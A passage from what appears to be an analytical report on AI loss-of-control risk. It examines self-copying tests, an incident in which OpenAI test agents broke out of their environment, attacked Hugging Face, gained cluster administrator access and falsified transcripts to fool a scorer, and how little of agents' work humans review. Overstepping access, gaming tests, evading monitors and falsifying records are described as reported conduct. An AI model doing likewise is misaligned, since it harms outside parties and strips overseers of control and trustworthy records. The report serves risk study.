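The researchers caught the agent removing the marker because they had a complete history of every change to the code, which the agent did not control. On a hidden cluster, the system might control both the work and the record of it. But falsifying a cluster's several sets of logs is much harder than removing a marker from one program, and neither episode tested anything like that.

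### What a success rate leaves out

All the copying tests above measure what a model can do when instructed, and a model that copies itself in 81% of those runs might never do so otherwise. It is therefore somewhat reassuring that the institute found no spontaneous attempts, but a model's inclination to copy itself varies a great deal with the situation. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, after researchers trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. The rate in the comparison condition was 0.5%.

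Even an attempt rate of 0.5% would matter at a large company, because a model that had 10,000 such opportunities would make about 50 attempts. The number of opportunities, and whether anyone notices the first attempt, may therefore matter more than the model's average behaviour.

The targets in these tests also had far weaker defences than a leading developer would. Air and colleagues' targets had no intrusion detection and stored their passwords in places where a real application rarely would. A high score on such targets shows that a neglected university server might be at risk, but provides very little evidence about the risk to a closely guarded data centre.

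In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on how well they measured abilities and tendencies such as deception and self-preservation. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative" because the only two studies they assessed on it had conflicting results. None of the 19 gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in real use. Their search ended in August 2025, so it missed the end-to-end tests of 2026, which would probably change the assessment of ability more than that of real-world success.

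Uuk and colleagues suspect that nobody can responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. A trial with real internet access and real victims could cause the kind of incident it was meant to prevent. A sealed network avoids that danger but is much less realistic.

A low score can be misleading too. Air and colleagues did not tune their software for any particular model, and the UK AI Security Institute accepts that it may generally underestimate what models can do. A model might also deliberately underperform. The institute found that some models can do this convincingly when asked. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts for signs that models had done so without being asked and found none, although a few models noticed the test and acted differently. The search relied on what the models wrote, so it could have missed a model that did not write down its reasoning.

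Even an accurate low score soon goes out of date. In November 2025, a developer that considered a 50% success rate dangerous would have cleared Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 16%. Three months later, the model's successor scored 81%.

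## What AI agents have done in real systems

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. No person had told them to, so the attack is better evidence of what agents do when nobody asks than the controlled tests are, although it is a single, unusual case.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how the agents behaved and what they wrote in their reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt did the study for Redwood Research and METR, a group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's own technical report, published at about the same time, covers a longer period and more of the security failures.

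### Ten weeks of warnings

The trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but OpenAI had accidentally given it no way to reach them. The agent kept trying, and attempted to get out through a shared service that supplied software packages to the company's agents. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file used the same service to leave a note asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board.

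By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service, partly by using information from the board. A month later, agents taking a cybersecurity test gained administrator access to the service.

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this at least three times. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to the cybersecurity test and recognised the improvised board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic knocked the service offline, responders found the administrator-level break-in. They rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and blocked the routes they knew about. The company says the leaders handling incidents did not grasp the board's significance at the time. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

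The first note came 69 days before OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The earlier calculation of the weekly chance of discovery assumes that a system is stopped once it is found. In this case, people repeatedly found the activity but treated it as a technical fault or a limited security problem, which gave the agents nearly as much time as if nobody had looked.

### The attack on Hugging Face

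The test that OpenAI restarted, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs have flaws too limited for this, which makes their tasks impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model had ever solved.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran an internal research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

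On 8 July, agents began leaving one another notes again. More than 50 joined a new message board within a few hours, and Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Most of these agents were stuck, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were ones that no model had ever solved.

The agents had a way to cheat within four hours of the board's creation, according to *'Warning shots' for AI* by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. They could work out the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned a perfect score. But they had read the test's published description and expected a second check, in which an AI model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by cheating. The agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI wasn't running.

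The agents divided the work. One agent that was running out of budget passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent sent roughly 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Some groups tried to replace their impossible target programs with solvable ones. Others tried to find out how the scorer worked or to alter their own transcripts.

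The agents attacked Hugging Face as part of their research into the scorer, because they thought private data there might contain clues. On 10 July, one of them found account credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. By the next morning, agents could read files they had no right to see on a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly.

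OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. It announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

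In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the three investigators, Dwarkesh Patel quotes Hugging Face's description of a "self-respawning fleet across 11 nodes". The software persisted on another company's machines. Deleting the individual programs would not have removed it, and Hugging Face had to rebuild one of its core clusters from scratch. But according to OpenAI, the software took its instructions from agents still running at OpenAI. The model itself had not moved, so this was an attack directed from outside rather than an escaped copy.

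### Administrator access inside OpenAI

The agents also broke further into OpenAI. On 13 July, they regained administrator access to the rebuilt package service. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to gain administrator access again. This model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major model.

Agents then gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and created connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the monitoring credentials to hide anything.

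That monitoring tool had already raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, almost four hours before agents took control of an underlying machine at 15:59. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. The alert didn't prevent one of the most serious steps, but it did lead people to shut the agents down the same day.

This episode resembles Yudkowsky's suggestion more closely than the Hugging Face attack does, because it happened on the machines of a company that trains leading models. Outsiders know much less about it. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, calls it the more concerning of the two and points out that the METR and Redwood investigation didn't cover it. Lovely (2026), in *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control*, objects that OpenAI has not explained what control of the cluster meant.

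Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that she didn't know what the agents could have done with the cluster. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, thought it plausible, though unlikely, that they could have copied out their own weights or set up a rogue deployment. OpenAI does not report that either happened.

Until 13 July, according to Cotra, the agents couldn't start new agents. Each had a fixed budget, and for risky experiments coordinators had to recruit agents that were about to finish. She thinks that if an agent had found an easy way to launch more, it would probably have posted the method on the board, and others would have used it to start a rogue deployment. By 19 July, agents may have had the permissions needed to launch new agents.

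### Falsified transcripts

The clearest false records in this incident were transcripts in which an agent appeared to run one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 of these among about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. The ones they found were all small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared in the transcript with the output "SPOOFTEST".

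More agents were interested in falsifying their transcripts than managed to do it. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset clearly considered tampering with their transcripts, and the estimate rises to about 50% under a looser definition. At least a dozen contributed to the method that worked, and several seem to have crashed their own machines while testing it. By 11 July, agents could replace a command's output completely, whereas earlier versions of the method could only add text to it.

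Many agents also aimed to erase the record of what they had already done. They predicted that the scorer would fail them because their transcripts showed they had seen the flag early, which they called being "poisoned". The investigators found no successful cases up to 13 July, but couldn't rule out later ones.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of an agent's actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. However, Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the actual transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two statements might concern different attempts or different sets of logs. Until somebody explains the difference, it would be unwise to assume that the monitors' logs were unaffected.

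The agents changed the transcript but not their written reasoning, where they openly announced each test and celebrated when it worked. This made the falsification much easier to find. The investigators suspect the agents had learned not to worry about a scorer reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. A system that also hid its reasoning would be harder to catch, even if it changed the transcript no more skillfully.

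These agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people. One agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine diagnostic, presumably so nobody would look at it closely. Agents more often tried to get past automated security checks, usually when a check blocked their next step.

Yudkowsky's second link requires more sustained deception, with records that keep a cluster's operators misinformed for as long as the improvement takes. The agents could alter the record of their own commands, but they did not make OpenAI's network and access logs look normal, and those logs exposed them on 19 July.

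### Why they did it

The strongest evidence on motive is what the agents wrote while they worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to a task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
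| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The classifier judged that about 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, but the overall pattern of agents trying to pass a test fits the messages on the board.

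OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for submitting the copy, which made similar behaviour more likely. During one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and serious cases of unauthorised sharing between agents rose sharply.

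Some of this training took place while the message board and the route to the internet were open. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* describes the result as a feedback loop. Behaviour that OpenAI hadn't understood was helping to shape the model that came out of the training. This was an accidental version of a danger Shlegeris described, in which a system corrupts its successors. The loop falls short of self-improvement, because OpenAI ran the training and there is no sign that the agents were trying to change their own weights.

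It seems to have mattered more that the tasks were impossible than that they involved hacking. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra pointed to a biology task that required a tool that didn't exist, where the agent also broke out of its enclosure and cheated. Persistence mattered too, as OpenAI found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the message board.

Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own score and would help only the others, so a wish to score well doesn't explain everything they did. Many of them thought they had already failed and so had little to lose, but one had a very large budget left when other agents talked it into ending its run. Patel suggested that training in collaboration and the agents' near-identical starting points both contributed to this cooperation. The cooperation made the group more capable, because an agent working alone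 could not have run some of the experiments.

Many agents also recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote that Hugging Face was outside its scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few held back. While the agents were using a hacked machine, one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, saying it would be social engineering.

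Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone. Patel had argued that any conspiracy among AI agents would collapse as soon as one of them reported it, but he withdrew the objection after reading the results. The objection still has some force for a mixture of independently trained models, but nearly all of these agents ran the same model, so they tended to make the same choices.

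### What the investigators could check

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the investigation's dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, but the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

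OpenAI had locked away the research model after the incident, so nobody outside the company could repeat the test with one condition changed, such as removing the impossible tasks.

The investigators' picture of the incident changed greatly as they received more data. The first set had about 285 transcripts, which Cotra later said covered about 30% of the agents on the board. The final set covered more than 90% of the agents' activity there. The investigators could reconstruct the large shared projects only on their third visit, and they would have missed most of what happened if they had stopped after the second.

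Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and sometimes adopted the perspective of the agent it was studying. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The researchers saw no specific sign that the model was lying, but they doubt they would have caught it.

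The broad facts are nevertheless well supported. OpenAI and the investigators agree on the sequence of events, and Hugging Face's records helped link the attack to OpenAI. The weakest findings, such as how often the agents thought about deceiving people, depend on the AI's judgement of thousands of pages of reasoning.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI stopped the test on 19 July and blocked it from running again the next day. By 23 July, it had locked down the weights and reported shutting down the work that used the research model's family, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. It ended all training and use of the research model and models derived from it on 25 July.

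The company has since tightened the isolation of its test machines and is changing how it trains models and handles incidents. It also says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Even if that is true, an earlier warning helps only if whoever receives it is willing to stop an important test, and the alert in June also reached the right people in time.

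### Other reported incidents

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

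The UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its own tests, or about one for every six runs, though several could have come from the same run. The count is more useful than most incident figures because the institute also reported the number of runs, but it can't be matched to any single step in Yudkowsky's suggestion.

An agent called ROME reportedly used GPUs to mine cryptocurrency during its training. If so, this is the most literal case of an AI system diverting chips to a purpose nobody had approved. But mining produces money, which a system would still have to turn into more compute or a better model.

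| Case | Access to compute | False records | Unobserved self-improvement | Growth to lethal capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Yes, ran code on 41 servers | Small tests in about 7% of transcripts | No retraining, but shared tools made the group more capable | No |
| OpenAI's agents inside OpenAI | Yes, administrator access to a research cluster | Not independently examined after 13 July | None reported | No |
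| Anthropic's four incidents | Yes, entered outside systems | No attempt at concealment found | None reported | No |
| ROME | Reportedly used GPUs for mining | None reported | None reported | No |

The first link therefore appeared repeatedly, and the second in a limited form. No agent in these cases is known to have copied model weights or retrained itself unobserved. The Hugging Face agents came closest to the third link by sharing techniques and building better tools, which is the least demanding kind of self-improvement. Later agents benefited from that work, but their underlying model did not change.

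The access itself was limited, since running commands on a server that processes datasets is very different from controlling hundreds of AI chips for weeks. OpenAI's research cluster might have offered more, depending on what its administrators could start from there.

These cases can't show how often agents behave like this. OpenAI has not published exactly how many agents it launched. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 100,000, about 1% to 6% joined the message board. That share applies only to unusually persistent models with many impossible tasks and a shared service, not to ordinary use.

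The published cases also don't show how many incidents went unnoticed. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that the world knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because the agents also attacked another company. Cotra complains that no standard process requires developers to track and report such incidents. The published cases probably over-represent agents that acted conspicuously or harmed an outsider, since quiet ones inside a company are harder to find and easier to keep private.

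### How close this came to a takeover

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) compares the attack with the cheating that AI agents were known for six months earlier, such as editing the tests meant to check their work. She writes that, by that comparison, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, she said that the earlier cheating took minutes or hours and usually involved one agent, while these agents pursued projects over several days, collected resources without knowing exactly how they would use them, and accepted losses for the sake of the group.

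Cotra expects the next step to be a rogue deployment inside an AI company. If today's agents can't already establish one that lasts, she thinks agents will probably be able to within six months, unless security improves dramatically. She imagines 100 to 10,000 unrecorded agents running on a small share of a company's chips. They could recruit each new model or corrupt its training while the company handed over more and more of its research to AI.

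This route avoids the main problem with the neglected cluster, where a copy falls behind because it has to do its own research. A hidden group inside the company doesn't have to improve anything at first, because the company keeps producing stronger models for it to recruit. The last chance to correct the system could then pass while the group was still small and fairly weak, as Yudkowsky suggested, even though the company made most of the improvements.

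OpenAI describes the incident as "an outlier scenario" and attributes it to a combination of impossible tasks, models trained to persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals. The tests also ran without the safeguards the company uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, the production instructions and software made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. Alan Woodward's objection to the phrase "rogue AI" supports a similar reading.

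The evidence for this reading is good. Agents that wanted freedom for its own sake would presumably have hidden from people, but these agents barely thought about people. Their activity on 19 July was so conspicuous that OpenAI caught them within hours. Most of what they did also makes sense as an extremely determined attempt to pass an exam.

But the history makes "outlier" a doubtful description. The agents built a message board in May and lost it when OpenAI rebuilt the service in July, but agents had a new one within two days of the restart. The same conditions will recur unless developers remove them, because large training programmes will always contain some broken tasks and companies want models that don't give up. Anthropic's incidents also involved a configuration error and a model that pursued its task too hard. Attributing an incident to a configuration failure doesn't show that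 such incidents are rare.

An agent that wants only to pass a test can still do harm, because it may have reasons to gather computing power, deceive whoever is checking, and stay running until it succeeds. Cotra suspects the agents ignored people mainly because the published description mentioned an automated scorer. If it had said that human reviewers would read the transcripts, as METR's reviewers do, she thinks the agents might have put the same effort into deceiving the reviewers. Her explanation is plausible but untested, and no one can test it on the research model while OpenAI keeps that model locked away.

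Her figure of 50% is harder to defend as a measurement, because she presents it as a feeling and nobody knows how long the whole path is. The agents completed the parts that current models are best at, breaking into computers and sharing what they find. They had not yet shown that they could run copies of themselves in secret, stay hidden from people looking for them, or influence a new model without being caught. Those steps could be much harder, or they could become feasible quickly, as copying did in Palisade's tests.

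Cotra concedes that slower progress would give people more chances to find a hidden group, but she thinks a group that was careful from the start could use the extra time to entrench itself. The July agents were careless, and OpenAI still took ten weeks to understand what it was seeing.

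## How much AI research is done by AI, and how much people see

Yudkowsky's suggestion sharply separates improvement that people supervise from improvement that nobody watches. By late 2026 this distinction had become less clear inside the leading companies, because AI agents were doing much of the work on their own successors with full permission, and producing more of it than anyone could read.

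### Ratings by the company's own models

Anthropic estimates that Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also reports how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its compute.

Epoch's rating scale has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "collaborates" when it does large chunks of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the results. It "leads" when it completes most of a task from a broad request, while people supervise, correct it and approve the result. Even the 26% therefore had a person in charge. Anthropic rated more than 90% of the work as "collaborates" or above, and found no category in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

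Anthropic used its own models to do the rating, which is the weakest part of the method. A model may miss the same things when rating work as when doing it. If it rates from written records, those records won't include a decision that two researchers reached over lunch, and the model may attribute that decision to Claude.

The result is fairly sensitive to such errors, because about 65% of the work is rated just one level below "leads". The true AI-led share would be about 32% if the raters placed a tenth of those tasks too low, and about 20% if they placed a quarter of the AI-led tasks too high. But neither error would explain a rise from 1% to 26%, unless the raters became much more generous between February and August.

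The figure for code involves less judgement, though it still depends on what is counted. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Earlier in the year, according to The Decoder, Claude wrote over 80% of production code, and the company's leaders put the share above 90% only when they included scripts and experiments.

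Counting code also doesn't show who decided what to build or whether anybody read the result. Anthropic has warned that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Tom's Hardware reports that the company calls lines of code a poor proxy for output and admits that an earlier eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the real gain.

### OpenAI's count of agent hours

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, compares the hours worked by AI agents and people in the company's research organisation. Before June, the agents worked fewer hours in total than people did. In mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. By November, the ratio had reached 5.7.

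The company also found that, over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, so this result has some of the same weakness as Anthropic's ratings.

High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI's statement is better evidence that people direct the research, because choosing an experiment takes far fewer words than programming it. Agents could make many of the choices while planning remained a small fraction of their text.

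OpenAI's researchers also asked each other for help less often. Posts to one of the main internal support channels fell, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because few people came. This is probably good for productivity, but each question had let a colleague see what someone else's experiment was doing.

### Twice as fast

AI writes nine-tenths of the code, but research goes less than ten times faster because the remaining steps take as long as before. If AI did half of the process instantly and left the other half unchanged, research would go only twice as fast.

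METR found roughly that speed-up after examining Anthropic's data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the speed-up to AI. On a simple reading, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

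The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

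METR nevertheless saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, and past doubts in this area have not held up well. In 2025, for example, Ege Erdil, co-founder of a company that makes training data for AI programmers, said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that models were very far from doing even fairly simple software tasks alone.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Even with private access, METR could not determine how much AI research had been automated. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold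 for automated research. The threshold is much less useful as a warning if experts are still debating months later whether it was crossed.

### Fifty transcripts a week

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research, examines how much of this work people review. It uses "handoff" for the gradual transfer of all AI research to agents inside a company, and distinguishes between doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. The handoff is complete when agents develop their successors with no person directing, reviewing or authorising anything. Companies expect to reach this point between 2027 and 2028.

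Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. After automated filtering and summarising, human safety reviewers read about 50, or between one in a million and one in two million of the total. OpenAI's figures imply a higher but still very small share, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

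These figures leave out the researcher who asked for the work and presumably looks at the results. Reviewers also don't need to read millions of harmless transcripts, as long as the dangerous ones end up among the 50. If the monitors flagged nine in ten dangerous transcripts but the filter then chose at random, a person would see about one in 2,200 of the dangerous ones. Whether a person sees a dangerous transcript therefore depends almost entirely on the filter, which is also AI, and Anthropic "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps.

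Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing the monitors and the people together by planting flaws, such as a code change that opens a back door, and counting how many get past both. American airport security does something similar by adding fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo Research has run such tests on the two companies' AI monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people behind them.

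People could not easily read more of what agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's agents worked six hours for each hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In one OpenAI project, about 10,000 agents produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that one person would need around 4,000 years to read those tokens full-time.

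The paper's summary describes safety assessments and release decisions as increasingly passing to agents, which goes further than the paper's evidence. The body of the paper finds that people still make the consequential decisions, though it gives early signs of change. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the person's only meaningful role was to set the direction.

A person's approval may also be weaker evidence of human judgment than it seems. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with an AI agent. The researchers had secretly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Such questions often have several reasonable answers, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. People might also think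 harder before releasing a powerful model. But a signed approval form wouldn't show whether the person had thought about the decision or simply accepted it.

### Reasoning that hides shortcuts and models that expect tests

Reviewers depend heavily on the reasoning models write down as they work. Investigators learned what OpenAI's agents were trying to do in July mainly by reading the agents' reasoning. An accident at Google shows how a company could lose that source of information.

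In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, Google describes a training run in which it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had become much more honest.

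This was one training run, and Google uses it to explain why it normally doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A careful developer can avoid the mistake, but it is harder to be confident that developers will always notice it, particularly when agents write the training code and other agents check it. As with the agent that removed the markers from its logs, the problem can arise without any plan to deceive.

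Tests can miss dangerous behavior if a model behaves well when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a dangerous model suspected a test that often, behaved well whenever it did, and misbehaved in half of the remaining tests, it would fail only one test in 50.

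A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and even if it does, it may not change its behaviour. A model that was just as suspicious in real work might behave well there too. The danger is a model that can tell tests from real work, so the 96% figure from tests is hard to interpret without the matching figure for ordinary use.

Pistillo and colleagues cite more direct evidence that current tests can miss misalignment. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers deliberately trained a misaligned model, called Hacker-Opus, and standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish it from the company's ordinary models.

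### A system with no need to hide

A system that already does research at a leading company, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, has little reason to look for a neglected cluster. If agents could use 1% of the company's compute for experiments of their own choosing, they would have as much compute as the escaped copy in the earlier illustration, and they would not fall behind as that copy did.

On this view, the critical moment comes through work that people have delegated to AI. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent influences the training of its successor, or sabotages the tests that would have exposed the successor's faults. The successor is more capable and does the same with the next model. Every computing job is correctly labelled and the cluster's records stay accurate throughout, but the test results and research findings may be false.

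The separation between authorised and rogue work has already partly broken down. The paper cites an October 2026 report from OpenAI that its own agents launched unmonitored deployments. Shlegeris's definition of a rogue deployment does not depend on motive, so these at least come close to being internal rogue deployments, although they began with agents doing authorised work.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see AI's role in AI research as a path to rapid acceleration and weaker human control, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. "Mundane" hardly describes agents that, by late 2026, lead a quarter of a company's research. But the sceptics could still be right that a tool can do most of the work without taking control of it.

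### What people can still stop

Authorised work is easier to stop than a hidden run because people know where the machines are. After the discovery on 20 July that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service its training relied on and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

OpenAI also reports a smaller case where an agent used an unauthorised route to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company ended the run two and a half hours after that. By contrast, if operators had a 5% chance each week of finding a system on a hidden cluster, they would take 20 weeks on average to find it.

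A fast agent can still do a lot in two and a half hours, and a serious incident could overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 transcripts a week, they would take almost two years to clear 5,000 flags. A company would surely work faster in an emergency, but nobody has shown how much faster.

Restricting one model also doesn't stop the research. When OpenAI put stricter security rules on its Astra models on 7 August, the number of GPUs running their experiments fell by 59% in a week, but other models made up about 85% of the drop. If those models had the same fault, the restriction would have helped much less than the fall in Astra's share suggests.

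As agents do more, pausing them also delays more work. Anthropic's agent sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. This is somewhat reassuring because people are still involved, but it also gives a company in a race a strong reason to remove those people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached fully autonomous self-improvement, but that it could come before most institutions are ready.

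The evidence from 2026 suggests that delegating research to AI had not brought the critical moment. People still set the direction of research, and they halted training when they saw a reason to. But they might not always see one. The agents in July were conspicuous and wrote down what they were doing. A system that behaved well in tests, left its shortcuts out of its reasoning and made only plausible research suggestions could give people no reason to stop it, even though they still could. People would then lose control gradually, and it would be very hard to determine afterwards when that had happened.

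Some people inside the companies want progress to wait for oversight. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that each company set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its systems had reached an agreed milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agrees that self-improvement must not happen without human oversight, but sees drawbacks in using loss as the limit. Pretraining loss doesn't capture later training by reward, where models learn much of their skill at coding and science. That training, or better tools, could therefore make an agent a considerably better AI researcher without bringing its developer any closer to the limit.

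## Who can see what runs on a cluster, and what the rules require

Yudkowsky did not explain what makes a cluster "less controlled". The most important differences for hiding a run are who holds the records, whether more than one organisation keeps its own set, and whether anyone compares them.

### Three kinds of cluster

A developer's own cluster produces the most detailed records, and the developer holds nearly all of them. They include job records, transcripts of what models did, and accounts that divide chip time among teams. A cloud company often owns the building and bills the developer for the whole site, but it doesn't know which team ran what. The electricity supplier has a meter reading for the site. Other outsiders can look inside only if the developer invites them or a court or regulator forces it to open its records.

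On a rented cluster, the cloud company and the customer each hold records. The cloud company knows who opened the account and how many chips they used for how long, because it charges for them. It also pays for the power. Only the customer knows what the jobs were for, since cloud companies generally promise not to look at customers' data. The customer also gets a regular bill, and a charge for 500 chips that nobody remembers renting should prompt questions.

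A small private cluster might belong to a university department, a start-up or a hobbyist. One administrator may hold all the records and read them only when a machine breaks. The owner has already bought the chips, so extra use produces no invoice and only raises an electricity bill that may cover the whole building. Yudkowsky's phrase fits this kind of cluster best, although a hidden system would also have the least computing power there.

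| | Developer's own cluster | Rented cloud cluster | Small private cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job records | Developer | Customer; the cloud company has total chip-hours | Owner, often one administrator |
| Bills | Developer's internal accounts; a landlord may bill for the whole site | Cloud company and customer | Usually none for chip use |
| Power data | Site operator and electricity supplier | Cloud company and electricity supplier | Building's owner and electricity supplier |
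| Outsiders who can check | Invited evaluators, regulators, courts | Regulators and courts, through either company | Almost nobody without a specific reason |

### Would anyone miss the chips?

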